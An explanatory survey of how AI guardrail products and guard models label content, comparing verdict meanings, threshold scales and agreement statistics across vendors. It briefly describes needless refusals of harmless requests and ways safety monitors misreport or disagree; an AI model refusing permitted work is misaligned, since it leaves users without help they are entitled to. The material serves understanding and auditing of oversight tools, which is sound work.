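# Differences in the meaning of safety verdicts across AI guardrail systems

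## What is a safety verdict, and how is agreement measured?

A guardrail is a classifier, filter or rule that checks the input, output or actions of an AI system and returns a verdict, such as "safe", "unsafe" or "blocked". Companies put guardrails around chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating other software) to catch requests for help with crime, abusive replies, leaks of personal data and attempts to hijack the system. Meta, Google, OpenAI, IBM, NVIDIA and many smaller organisations publish guardrails that report results in similar words, but those words do not always mean the same thing. The difference matters when a product combines verdicts from several guardrails, or when one organisation acts on another's verdict.

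### Where guardrails sit

Many guardrails are guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to check content. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, says that guard models classify a piece of content as safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, identify which policy it breaks. An input guard checks the user's message before the main model receives it. This can stop a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safety training) and save the cost of running the main model. An output guard checks the reply before it reaches the user, because a harmless-looking request can still produce a harmful answer. Some products use only one of the two.

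Agents also need checks on their tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, for example to read a file or send a payment. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) describes gateways that check the traffic between the tools and the agent's harness (the program that runs the model and carries out its requests), and policy engines that decide whether a particular action may run. A verdict on a tool call concerns an action rather than a piece of text.

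One product often runs several guardrails, partly because many existing tools treat harmful content and prompt injection (instructions planted in a model's input to hijack it) as separate tasks, often with a separate model for each, according to *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a guard model from the software company ServiceNow. Cost is another reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual production pattern as a cheap pattern-matching filter, then a guard model such as Meta's Llama Guard, then a validator for business rules and output format, with a further layer where conversations may escalate over several turns. Meta makes Llama Guard, while the product's developers would typically write the business rules, so even this ordinary arrangement mixes verdicts from separate sources. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) treats guardrails,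 and the rule sets and filter lists they read, as dependencies that developers add to a product like any other outside component.

### The four parts of a verdict

A verdict may cover up to four things, often in a single word: what the guardrail found (detection), whether that breaks a policy (judgement), what the system did about it (action) and who was notified (routing).

Suppose a pharmacy runs a chatbot, and a customer asks, "How many of my sleeping pills would be dangerous?" In the detection step, a guard model assigns the message to the category "self-harm" with a score of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pharmacy's policy allows questions about normal doses but requires special handling for any self-harm score above a threshold of 0.5. Since 0.62 exceeds the threshold, the judgement is that the message falls under the rule. The chatbot then takes the action of withholding its drafted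 answer and showing the number of a crisis line. Finally, in the routing step, the system sends a copy of the conversation only to the pharmacist on duty.

Now suppose a hospital's poisons unit uses the same guard model for its own staff. The same message gets the same score of 0.62, but the unit's policy permits questions about overdoses, so the assistant answers and nobody receives a notice. A third organisation, still testing the guardrail, might record a policy breach but let every answer through. All three could write "flagged" in their logs. Someone reading only the logs would not know whether the user got an answer or whether anyone had checked on them.

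A model can detect a difference between a safe and an unsafe scene and still misjudge one or both. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) tested models on 600 pairs of scenes, one safe and one unsafe. Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe scene the higher score in 88.0% of pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40.0%. Labelling both scenes correctly is harder than ranking them correctly, so the raw gap overstates the problem. Even so, for all fourteen models in the study, ranking exceeded a baseline built by swapping labels. In many pairs, the scores reflected a difference between the scenes that was missing from the labels.

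Other label sets specify the action a system should take. *SafeGesture* (2026), a test of how AI models interpret hand gestures in images, labels each gesture by the response it calls for in a given scenario, not by how the image looks in isolation. There are five labels: halt at once, slow down or monitor more closely, call for help, carry on, and check with a human. The first three all call for intervention, but translating them into "high", "medium" and "low" would invent an order, because calling for help and monitoring more closely are different responses, not different degrees of severity.

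### Semantic drift

Semantic drift is a difference in what the same verdict label means, either between systems or in one system over time. For example, one maker might use "flagged" for any faint sign of self-harm, while another uses it only for a clear breach of policy. The meaning can also change within one system when its maker retrains the model or moves a threshold, so that "flagged" now covers messages the guardrail passed a month earlier.

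"Semantic drift" is not a settled technical term for this problem. Linguists use it for the way words change meaning over generations. *Know When To Stop* (2024) notes that researchers have given the term various meanings, and uses it for generated text that strays from the subject of its prompt. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) applies it to industrial AI agents that lack shared definitions. One platform did not ensure that two agents used the same version of those definitions, and agents could use different names for the same part of a factory.

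In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026) come closest to the sense of agreement that matters for guardrails. They imagine one agent instructing another to "flag high-risk cases". The first agent means any concern, but the second looks only for severe cases, so they miss real threats while appearing to enforce the same policy. The researchers also warn that fine-tuning and model updates can undo two agents' agreement on terms.

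Three older ideas address most of the same questions. The first, construct validity, comes from the social sciences and concerns whether a measurement captures the intended concept. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which is not the same as a new offence. "Unsafe" has the same difficulty, because nobody can observe safety directly.

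Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate four levels of measurement: a broad background concept, an explicit definition, the instrument that applies the definition, and the resulting measurements. For a guardrail, these would be the general idea of harm, the written policy, the classifier with its threshold, and the verdicts. Separating them is useful because two guardrails can disagree either because they follow different definitions or because they apply the same definition differently. Better engineering can reduce the second kind of disagreement, but the first is about what should count as harm. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) isolated the effect of definitions by having one model label the same 392 conversations using six different definitions. The choice of definition mattered little for hate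 speech and much more for non-violent crime.

Database researchers also use the term semantic heterogeneity when similar data have different meanings in independently built databases. Siegel and Madnick, in *A Metadata Approach to Resolving Semantic Conflicts*, illustrated this in 1991 with a table of share prices. One column listed 115.25 for IBM, which was the latest trade price in US dollars, and 1107.25 for a Spanish telecoms company, which was the latest nominal price in pesetas. Nothing in the column showed this difference. They also noted that a source might switch from French francs to European Currency Units, and the application reading the data would carry on as before. They proposed attaching a description of its meaning to each value.

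The third idea, label inconsistency, comes from work on training data. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) combined nine safety datasets and found similar violations under different names. Similar items can also have contradictory labels within one dataset. *VModA* (2025), a study of image moderation, found that some labels in one dataset were wrong because its makers had taken still frames from pornographic videos and labelled them all as pornographic, although some showed nothing explicit.

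### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement between two guardrails is the share of items on which they return the same label, known as raw agreement or percent agreement. Suppose that two guardrails check the same 1,000 prompts with these results:

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| **A passes** | 30 | 900 | 930 |
| **Total** | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

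They agree on 40 + 900 = 940 prompts, so raw agreement is 94%. Much of this agreement would occur by chance. Each guardrail flags 7% of prompts and passes 93%. If each did so at random, both would flag 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5% of prompts and both would pass 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5%, so chance agreement is about 87%.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes this chance component:

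kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.940 − 0.870) ÷ (1 − 0.870), or about 0.54. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so the guardrails achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. On a widely used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate", though its creators based the cut-offs on their own opinion.

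Raw agreement is high here because unsafe prompts are rare. Of the 940 agreements, 900 are prompts that neither guardrail flagged. A guardrail that never flagged anything would agree with guardrail B 93% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. Among the 100 prompts that at least one guardrail flagged, the two agreed on only 40. If each guardrail had flagged half of all prompts, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88.

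Kappa can also hide whether one guardrail is simply stricter than the other. If guardrail A alone flagged 60 prompts and guardrail B alone flagged none, A would be the stricter of the two, and moving one threshold might remove much of the disagreement. Raw agreement would still be 94% and kappa would rise only from 0.54 to 0.55, so the difference would be clear only from the table.

Kappa can also be very low when one label dominates, even if raters mostly agree. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether each trial randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. Gwet's AC1, an alternative statistic, was 0.88, and Zec and colleagues suggest that researchers might always prefer it. That advice is doubtful for guardrails, because the rare flagged prompts are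 the ones that matter. One evaluator put every trial in the "individual" group, so the panel never agreed unanimously on a community trial, but this is hard to tell from AC1. In the guardrail example, AC1 would be 0.93, almost the same as raw agreement. The study's low kappa is also very uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval ran from −1 to 1.

Three other statistics appear often in studies of guardrails and human reviewers:

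- Fleiss' kappa extends the same idea to more than two raters, provided that each item receives the same number of ratings.
- Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings and can handle ordered labels such as "low", "medium" and "high".
- Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement in a different way, which makes it less sensitive to rare labels.

Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, advise reporting at least two measures of agreement and warn against comparing kappa values across studies except in broad terms. They also note that the statistics are meaningful only if raters interpret the scale in the same way. If one guardrail uses "unsafe" to report a detection and another uses it to report a judgement, kappa can still be calculated, but it will mix differences in what the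 guardrails found with differences in what "unsafe" means.

### Recall, precision and false positive rate

Agreement statistics compare two guardrails without assuming that either is correct. Tests of a single guardrail compare its verdicts with reference labels, often from human reviewers, that the testers assume are correct. Suppose the columns for guardrail B in the table came from human reviewers, who judged 70 of the 1,000 prompts unsafe.

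Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guardrail flags. Guardrail A flags 40 of the 70 unsafe prompts, so its recall is 57%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe. Guardrail A flags 70 prompts, of which 40 are unsafe, so its precision is also 57%. The two figures match only because A and the reviewers happened to flag the same number of prompts. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the guardrail flags. Guardrail A flags 30 of the 930 safe prompts, or about 3%. Some studies report specificity, the share of safe items that the guardrail lets through, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. Many also report F1, a single score that combines precision and recall.

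Guardrail A flags only 3% of safe prompts, but safe prompts are so numerous that they make up 30 of its 70 flags. Precision therefore depends heavily on the proportion of unsafe prompts in the test. Artificial Analysis used ToxicChat, a dataset of real chatbot traffic in which roughly 7% of prompts are toxic, and XSTest, a hand-written dataset in which 200 of 450 prompts are unsafe. A guardrail with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% on both would have a precision of about 58% on ToxicChat and 94% on XSTest.

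All of these figures also depend on whose labels are used as the reference. The guard models in that comparison returned verdicts in several forms, including "harmful" or "unharmful" and yes-or-no scores. The testers converted each verdict to "safe" or "unsafe" and scored it against the dataset's labels. If a guardrail's policy permits something that the dataset's annotators labeled unsafe, such a test counts a miss even when the guardrail applied its policy correctly.

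## What do products mean by "flagged", "blocked" and "escalated"?

The largest AI providers document what their guardrails' labels mean. OpenAI offers a moderation endpoint, a free service that classifies text and images. Microsoft runs content filters around the models on its Azure cloud, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) does the same through Bedrock Guardrails. Google has filters for its Gemini models and a separate screening service called Model Armor. Anthropic runs classifiers on requests to its Claude models. Developers can also download guard models and run them themselves, such as Meta's Llama Guard, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), Google's ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard from Alibaba's Qwen team.

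The table sorts these products' labels by how the documentation describes them, even where the word suggests something else. Documentation shows what a maker intends a label to mean, but not how the guardrail behaves.

| Guardrail | Detection | Judgement | Action | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | "flagged", category flags, scores | – | – | – |
| Azure content filters | "detected", severity from "safe" to "high" | – | "filtered", "redacted" | – |
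| Bedrock Guardrails | confidence from "NONE" to "HIGH" | "detected" | "BLOCKED", "NONE"; "DENY" for the intended action | – |
| Gemini API | probability from "negligible" to "high" | – | error code "safety" | – |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | probability and severity | – | "blocked", "SAFETY" | – |
| Model Armor | confidence level | verdict to block | left to the calling service | – |
| Anthropic's classifiers | – | policy category, such as "cyber" | "refusal" | "fallback" to another model |
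| Llama Guard 4 | – | "safe", "unsafe", category codes | – | – |
| WildGuard | – | "harmful request", "harmful response" | "response refusal" | – |
| ShieldGemma | – | "Yes", "No", or the probability of "Yes" | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard | – | "safe", "controversial", "unsafe", category | refusal line | – |

Some placements are debatable. For example, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard report whether the main model refused, which is another system's action. "Detected" appears in two columns because Azure uses it for a finding, while AWS defines it as content that breaches the customer's own configuration.

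### "Flagged" and "detected"

In OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, "flagged" means that the moderation model classifies the content as potentially harmful. The model scores each item from 0 to 1 in thirteen categories, such as harassment and violence. According to OpenAI's technical reference, *Moderations*, "flagged" is true if any category is flagged. The guide's example is a frame from a war film, which gets a violence score of 0.86 and is flagged. The flag is correct under the category's definition, which covers any depiction of death, violence or physical injury, but a film site would have no reason to remove the picture.

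OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic blocking decision, although the guide also calls the category results "violation flags", which suggests a judgement against a policy. A flag doesn't block anything by itself. When a developer requests moderation together with a generated reply, the main model writes the reply as usual, and the developer has to check the results before showing it to anyone. If the application streams the reply word by word, the scores arrive only after the whole text is complete, when the user may already have read it.

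A refusal can also trigger the flag. Suppose a user asks how to make a weapon, and the chatbot declines and explains the danger. OpenAI warns that such a safety-aware reply may still be flagged because it discusses harmful content. A team that counted flagged replies as chatbot failures would then include some correct refusals.

Content can also go unflagged because the endpoint did not check it. Seven of the thirteen categories, including sexual content involving minors, work only on text. If a developer sends an image alone, the endpoint returns a score of 0 for those seven, which looks the same as a clean result. A moderation step can also fail and return an error instead of scores.

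Azure's documentation separates the finding from the response more clearly. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes optional checks for jailbreaks, copyrighted material, personal data and other problems, each with a "detected" field and a "filtered" field. A customer can run each check in annotate mode, which reports flagged content but lets it through, or in filter mode, which reports and removes it. In Microsoft's sample response, the check for copied code has "detected" set to true and "filtered" set to false, so the user receives the code and the developer receives the matching public repository's address and the licence name.

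For its four main harm categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), Azure reports a severity level and a "filtered" field, but no "detected" field. By default, it filters content of medium or high severity, so a mildly hateful message is marked "low" and "not filtered". Anyone counting harmful messages by the "filtered" field would miss it.

Bedrock has a similar arrangement under different names. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three responses: block the content, mask it (replace a name or an email address with a tag) or only detect it. In detect mode, the guardrail takes no action and records its finding in a trace, a log of what each filter did. AWS gives a sample trace for a violence filter with these four values:

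- "detected" is true.
- "confidence" is LOW.
- "filterStrength" is HIGH.
- "action" is NONE.

The filter detected a slight sign of violence. The customer had chosen the highest filter strength, "HIGH", at which even a slight sign counts as a breach, and detect mode, which let the text through. Someone who read only "detected: true" and "HIGH" would probably think the incident was serious. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* also allows "NONE" as a confidence level, a filter strength or an action, which makes the results harder to interpret.

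Bedrock customers can also name topics that an assistant should avoid, such as investment advice. Each topic in the trace has a "type" and an "action". AWS's *GuardrailTopic* allows only one type, DENY, which is what the guardrail should do when it finds the topic. The action can be BLOCKED or NONE. In detect mode, a topic can therefore have the type DENY and the action NONE, and the user will have received an answer about it. Because every topic has the type DENY, the type doesn't show whether the guardrail blocked anything.

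AWS recommends detect mode for finding false positives before a guardrail goes live, and Google recommends the equivalent mode in Model Armor. Logs from this trial period can differ from logs of normal operation in only one field, so someone who later reads them together may confuse the two.

### "Blocked" and "refused"

Model Armor has an "inspect only" mode and an "inspect and block" mode. In "inspect and block" mode, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, Model Armor logs the violation and returns a verdict to block. The calling service must then stop the request. Other passages in the overview describe Model Armor itself as blocking prompts, as most readers would expect from the mode's name. If the calling service failed to act on the verdict because of a faulty integration, the content would go through, but Model Armor's log would still show a violation with a verdict to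 block.

Developers can use Gemini through the Gemini API or Google Cloud, and the two services report a block differently. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a block on the Gemini API returns an HTTP 400 (bad request) error with the reason "safety". On Google Cloud, a block returns a structured response with the content removed and the finish reason "SAFETY". Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* shows one such response, in which the category "dangerous content" has a probability of 0.95, a severity of 0.43 and the mark "blocked". Other finish reasons cover sensitive personal data and suspected repetition of source material ("recitation"), so a blocked reply on Google Cloud may contain nothing harmful.

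Google Cloud also has two settings that let all content through the adjustable filters. BLOCK_NONE still returns the scores, so that developers can apply their own rules, while OFF returns none. The page gives OFF as the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but a list further down marks BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE as the default. A developer who finds no safety ratings in a log would need to check the setting before concluding that the traffic was harmless.

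Anthropic's main label is "refusal". When one of its classifiers stops a request, the developer receives a successful response (HTTP 200) with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A monitoring tool that checks for errors would therefore miss a block on Claude, though it would detect one on the Gemini API. Anthropic also lists a refused request as "succeeded" in the results of a batch job, where a developer submits many requests together.

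"Refusal" also suggests that the model itself declined. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three separate events:

- A classifier stops the request or the reply. This is the case that carries the label "refusal".
- The input fails a validation or copyright check, and the developer receives a 400 error.
- Claude declines in its own words, and the developer receives ordinary text with no special label.

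Counting the label therefore misses every case in which Claude itself declined a request. Anthropic's wording elsewhere is inconsistent. A page for its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, presents the label as the simplest way to detect when "the model declines a request", but *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, an Anthropic help page, calls requests that the classifiers stop "blocked". AWS, which resells Claude, gives a sample response with the label "refusal" and an explanation that the request "was blocked".

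Not every refusal concerns harm, either. Anthropic's "cyber" and "bio" categories cover requests that could enable cyberattacks or biological harm, but "frontier_llm" covers requests that could help someone build a competing AI model, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. Another category, "reasoning_extraction", covers requests that ask Claude to write out its internal reasoning, and a developer can trigger it by asking for a "reasoning" field in a structured reply. Some refusals have no category, and Anthropic describes the blank as a normal, permanent value.

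Anthropic's billing rules suggest how far developers can trust each refusal category. The company charges for refusals that arrive before any output only in "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction", where it measured few false positives as of September 2026. It does not charge for such refusals in "cyber" or the catch-all "general_harms". So a "cyber" refusal is weaker evidence of bad intent than a "bio" refusal, although both have the same format.

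### "Safe", "unsafe" and "controversial"

The downloadable guard models return text or probabilities and leave the developer to decide what to do with them. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and follows "unsafe" with codes such as S1 for violent crimes. The verdict covers only the last message from the user or the assistant, not the whole conversation, though the model uses earlier messages as context. "Unsafe" could also apply to something as mild as a chatbot's help with a tax return, because category S6 covers specialised financial, medical or legal advice. Developers may rewrite the categories, so the same code can mean different things in two products that use the same model.

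ShieldGemma checks text against an explicit rule that the developer supplies, such as a ban on hate speech, and returns "Yes" if the text violates it. Google's *Model Page* says the model is designed to give the probability of "Yes" rather than the word itself, so the developer chooses a threshold. Google also warns that the model is highly sensitive to the wording of the rule. A reader needs to know both the rule and the threshold to understand what a "Yes" means.

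WildGuard answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was a refusal, and whether the reply was harmful. A "yes" can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on the question. AI2's *Model Card for WildGuard* gives an example in which a user asks how to rob a bank and the assistant declines. The answer is yes to the first two questions and no to the third. A tool that kept only one answer could record this exchange as dangerous or harmless, depending on which one it kept.

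*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) explains why it treats refusal separately from harm. If a user asks the routine programming question "How to kill a Python process?", a correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a harm label cannot distinguish them. The researchers tried to infer refusals from existing guard models' verdicts by treating every "safe" reply as a refusal and every harmful one as compliance. With Llama Guard 2, this gave an F1 score of 85.0 on harmful prompts, where a safe reply usually is a refusal, but only 64.1 when the test included harmless prompts. GPT-4, asked directly about refusal, scored 95.4 and 98.1 respectively. These models are old, but a newer guard model would have the same problem, because a safe reply to a harmless question is usually an answer.

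Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial". *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) defines "unsafe" as content that is generally harmful in most situations, and "controversial" as content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement between applications. The report calls the three labels severity levels, but "controversial" does not mean moderately harmful. For example, two companies might disagree about whether to allow detailed discussion of suicide methods in a crisis service, even if both consider the subject serious.

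The Qwen team did not find controversial items by comparing the policies of different organisations. It had few examples with that label, so it generated them in four steps:

1. It split its training data into two halves.
2. On each half, it trained a strict model and a loose model by changing the proportion of safe to unsafe examples. (The report is inconsistent about which proportion makes a model stricter.)
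3. It used the models from one half to label the other half.
4. Where the strict and loose models disagreed, it marked the item "controversial".

The label therefore identifies items near the line between safe and unsafe for one family of models under one policy. These may well be the items on which organisations differ, but the procedure does not test this.

Developers can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts it as safe. On the prompts in ToxicChat, the largest version of the model has an F1 score of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another safety dataset, strict mode scores higher, with 91.4 compared with 76.0 in loose mode. The Qwen3Guard report's headline average of 90.0 for English prompts uses the better mode for each of seven datasets. A product would normally have to pick one mode in advance, and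 using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, a rival guard model. The scores are better evidence that datasets differ in what they label unsafe than that Qwen3Guard beats its rivals.

### What "high" measures

All the settings in this table use the word "high", which may describe how bad the content is, how likely it is to be harmful, or how strict the filter is.

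| Setting | What "high" describes | What the guardrail stops |
|---|---|---|
| Azure severity threshold, as documented | Severity | Only high-severity content |
| Bedrock filter strength | Strictness | Content flagged with low, medium or high confidence |
| Gemini API, "block_only_high" | Probability | Only content with a high probability of harm |
| Google Cloud API, "BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH" | Probability or severity | Content that is high on either score |
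| Model Armor, "High" | Confidence | Only near-certain violations |

Bedrock's scale runs in the opposite direction to the others. A team that moved from Azure to Bedrock and kept its setting at "high" would go from the most lenient option to the strictest.

Probability and confidence are close in meaning, but severity is different. Google illustrates the difference between probability and severity with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first may be more likely to count as unsafe, but a reader might find the second more severe. The Gemini API blocks on probability alone. Google Cloud scores both, and its API by default blocks a reply if either score reaches the threshold. Google Cloud lists a low probability score with a high severity score as a possible combination. At BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH, its API would block a reply with those scores. The Google Cloud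 console, the web page where customers change the same filters by hand, uses only probability and would let the reply through at the matching setting.

OpenAI's scores measure confidence, while Azure's levels measure severity, even though many Azure customers run OpenAI's models. An answer on Microsoft's support forum, in *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API*, makes this distinction and adds that OpenAI's scores are not probabilities. An OpenAI score of 0.9 for violence therefore does not correspond to "high" on Azure. The war film frame scores high because the model is confident that it shows violence, which might still be mild.

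Customers do get the direction wrong. Kumar (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, asked on the same forum which setting would let severe content through. The documentation indicated "high", but the settings screen indicated "low". Kumar's team had spent four hours with Azure's support staff, who recommended "high", believing it would allow more. The next day Kumar reported that "high" had blocked more content than "low" in a test, so the screen was right and the documentation was out of date. Nobody from Microsoft confirmed this in the thread, and it rests on one customer's test of one configuration. The thread is still good evidence of confusion, since even the vendor's support staff got the direction wrong.

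Other documentation for Microsoft's filters uses the direction that Kumar's test contradicted. Bifrost's *Azure Content Safety*, the manual for a gateway that passes requests to Azure's service, describes the threshold "low" as the most strict and "high" as the least strict. In Microsoft's guide to content moderation for AI features in Windows, the setting "low" likewise returns the least risky content. These descriptions make sense if the setting is the lowest severity that the filter stops. But a developer could also read it as the amount of filtering, which would make "high" the most strict, and "content filter: high" fits that reading at least as well.

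Google avoids part of the problem by naming some settings after their effect: "Block few", "Block some" and "Block most". Even so, the Google Cloud page comments that BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH "will block most of the content that is classified as dangerous content", while the console calls blocking only at high probability "Block few". Google Cloud also has to explain in its Model Armor technical reference that a stricter level requires a lower value.

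### "Escalated"

None of the response formats described above has a field called "escalated". The word belongs to the products and procedures that developers build around a guardrail, and it covers at least four events with very different consequences for the user. (It can also describe the conversation itself, as when a user's requests grow more dangerous over several turns.)

A small filter may pass a doubtful message to a larger guard model for **a second automated check**, without any person seeing it. A developer could use Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label this way, sending only the items with that label for a second check. Anthropic's fallback also uses a second model, but to answer the user rather than to review the first verdict. When a classifier stops a request, the developer can have it sent automatically to another Claude model, and Anthropic notes that for some categories this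 may be a less capable one. For about an hour afterwards, later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the fallback model. Those replies carry no refusal and no "fallback" marker, so the developer can identify them only from the model name and the usage record.

**Human review.** OpenAI suggests that developers use its category results to fill human-review queues. The reviewers work for the developer, not for OpenAI. "Escalated" here means that the case is waiting for a reviewer's decision, and the user may already have received a reply. This differs from a call for help, where someone is asked to intervene in the situation and not just to interpret it.

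**Action against an account.** OpenAI's guide also mentions intervening with accounts that submit flagged content. This means judging a person rather than a message, usually from several messages, and the loose meaning of "flagged" could do real harm here. A novelist who writes war scenes might collect many violence flags without breaking any rule. Flags on the chatbot's replies should not count against the user, particularly when the reply was a refusal.

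**Referral to the authorities.** The company sends information about the user to an outside body. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material, which US law requires online providers to report to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes reports to the police. When Google Cloud blocks a prompt of this kind, it returns the code PROHIBITED_CONTENT, which, according to its documentation, "usually" means such material. A developer can tell from the response that the prompt was blocked, but not whether anyone reported it.

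## How often do guardrails disagree about the same content?

Two 2026 studies ran several guard models on the same text and found agreement (kappa) between 0.30 and 0.66, depending on the pair. This is well above chance but too low for one guardrail to substitute for another. In other comparisons, the lowest figures come from systems whose labels mean different things.

Agreement studies compare the guardrails' verdicts with one another, item by item. Accuracy studies, which are more common, score each guardrail separately against the same reference labels. An accuracy study can prove that two guardrails disagree if their error rates are far apart, but it can rarely prove that they agree.

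### Agreement between guard models

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models and four pretraining filters on 308,308 sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Pretraining filters remove unwanted text from web data before a developer trains a language model on it. The guard models were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which academic researchers released with a safety benchmark. All three have about 8 billion parameters, so size is unlikely to explain their differences. The researchers counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe.

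The table gives kappa for each pair of guard models and for each guard model paired with one of the filters, a simple list of sexual words.

| | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MD-Judge** | 0.34 | – | 0.60 |
| **Qwen3Guard** | 0.30 | 0.60 | – |
| **List of sexual words** | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

MD-Judge agreed more closely with the word list than with Llama Guard. The sample probably exaggerates this, because sentences flagged by a filter are far more common in it than in ordinary web text. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guard model. The paper reports 72,659 sentences that a filter flagged and 257,210 that no filter flagged, which add up to about 21,600 more than its stated total. The paper gives no explanation for the difference.

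The guard models' categories may explain why Llama Guard's verdicts differed from the others'. Of the sentences that no filter flagged, each guard model labelled between 3,921 and 10,800 unsafe. Intellectual property and privacy accounted for 69% of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts. MD-Judge put 75% of its own under "representation and toxicity", a category that includes offensive language. Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent illegal acts, politically sensitive topics and sexual content.

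Llama Guard was more lenient than MD-Judge on some sentences and stricter on others, depending on the region mentioned. Among sentences that mentioned Western Europe, Llama Guard flagged 6.5% and MD-Judge flagged 26.9%. Among sentences that mentioned Central America, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% and MD-Judge flagged 65.9%. Moving one threshold up or down therefore could not make their flagging rates match for both groups.

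Stranisci and colleagues interpret the Central American figures, and higher flag rates for mentions of women and transgender people, as evidence that these systems erase marginalised groups. In the Central American case, however, the list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of the same sentences. Many of them probably came from pages with sexual content, and the guard models may have flagged them for that content rather than for the region.

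The researchers also asked two linguistics students to review 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 91.3% of the content that guard models flagged and 88.5% of the content that filters flagged. The researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the sample probably contained few clear violations that all the systems would flag. The 91.3% figure is therefore not a false positive rate for guard models in normal use.

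The students also answered a different question from the guard models. They decided whether to remove a document from training data, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it, so they could find a sentence harmful and still want to keep it. For example, all three guard models flagged both an advertisement for call girls and a passage promoting webcam sex shows. The students recommended keeping the first, so that sex workers remain visible in the data, and removing the second as objectifying. With only two annotators, whose kappa with each other was 0.46, the exercise cannot show what people in general would keep.

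Guard models normally check conversations, so lone web sentences are an unusual test for them. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) instead compared verdicts on chatbot replies. They asked five open language models harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia articles that might contain the answer, and had Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma check the replies. Agreement (kappa) was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, but only 0.47 and 0.48 for the pairs that included ShieldGemma.

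The three guard models flagged similar shares of the replies (14%, 17% and 20%), but they differed in which categories of harm they caught. ShieldGemma had the narrowest scope because the researchers ran it with four policies: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material.

Agreement can be higher than this. *Latent Safety Probes* compared Llama Guard 3 with two large general-purpose models used as judges, on 200 items in each of several scenarios.

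In every scenario but one, the average kappa across the three pairs was at least 0.6, the pass mark set in *Latent Safety Probes* (2026).

Llama Guard 3 and a judge based on a Qwen model agreed poorly on outputs from most of the models tested in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Both labelled 5,040 outputs from six language models. Kappa was 0.42 for one model's outputs and below 0.1 for three others. For Llama 3.1 70B it was −0.24, meaning the judges agreed less often than chance would predict.

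The Qwen judge looked for "harmful compliance", meaning that the reply provides the harmful content the user requested, while Llama Guard's "unsafe" could cover any reply that touched on dangerous content, including a refusal that explained what it was refusing. By these definitions, Llama Guard should have been stricter, but the researchers found cases where it passed a general explanation of lock-picking that the Qwen judge flagged. Llama Guard also labeled 45% of empty replies unsafe, apparently because of the user's request. The researchers changed those verdicts to "safe" before calculating kappa.

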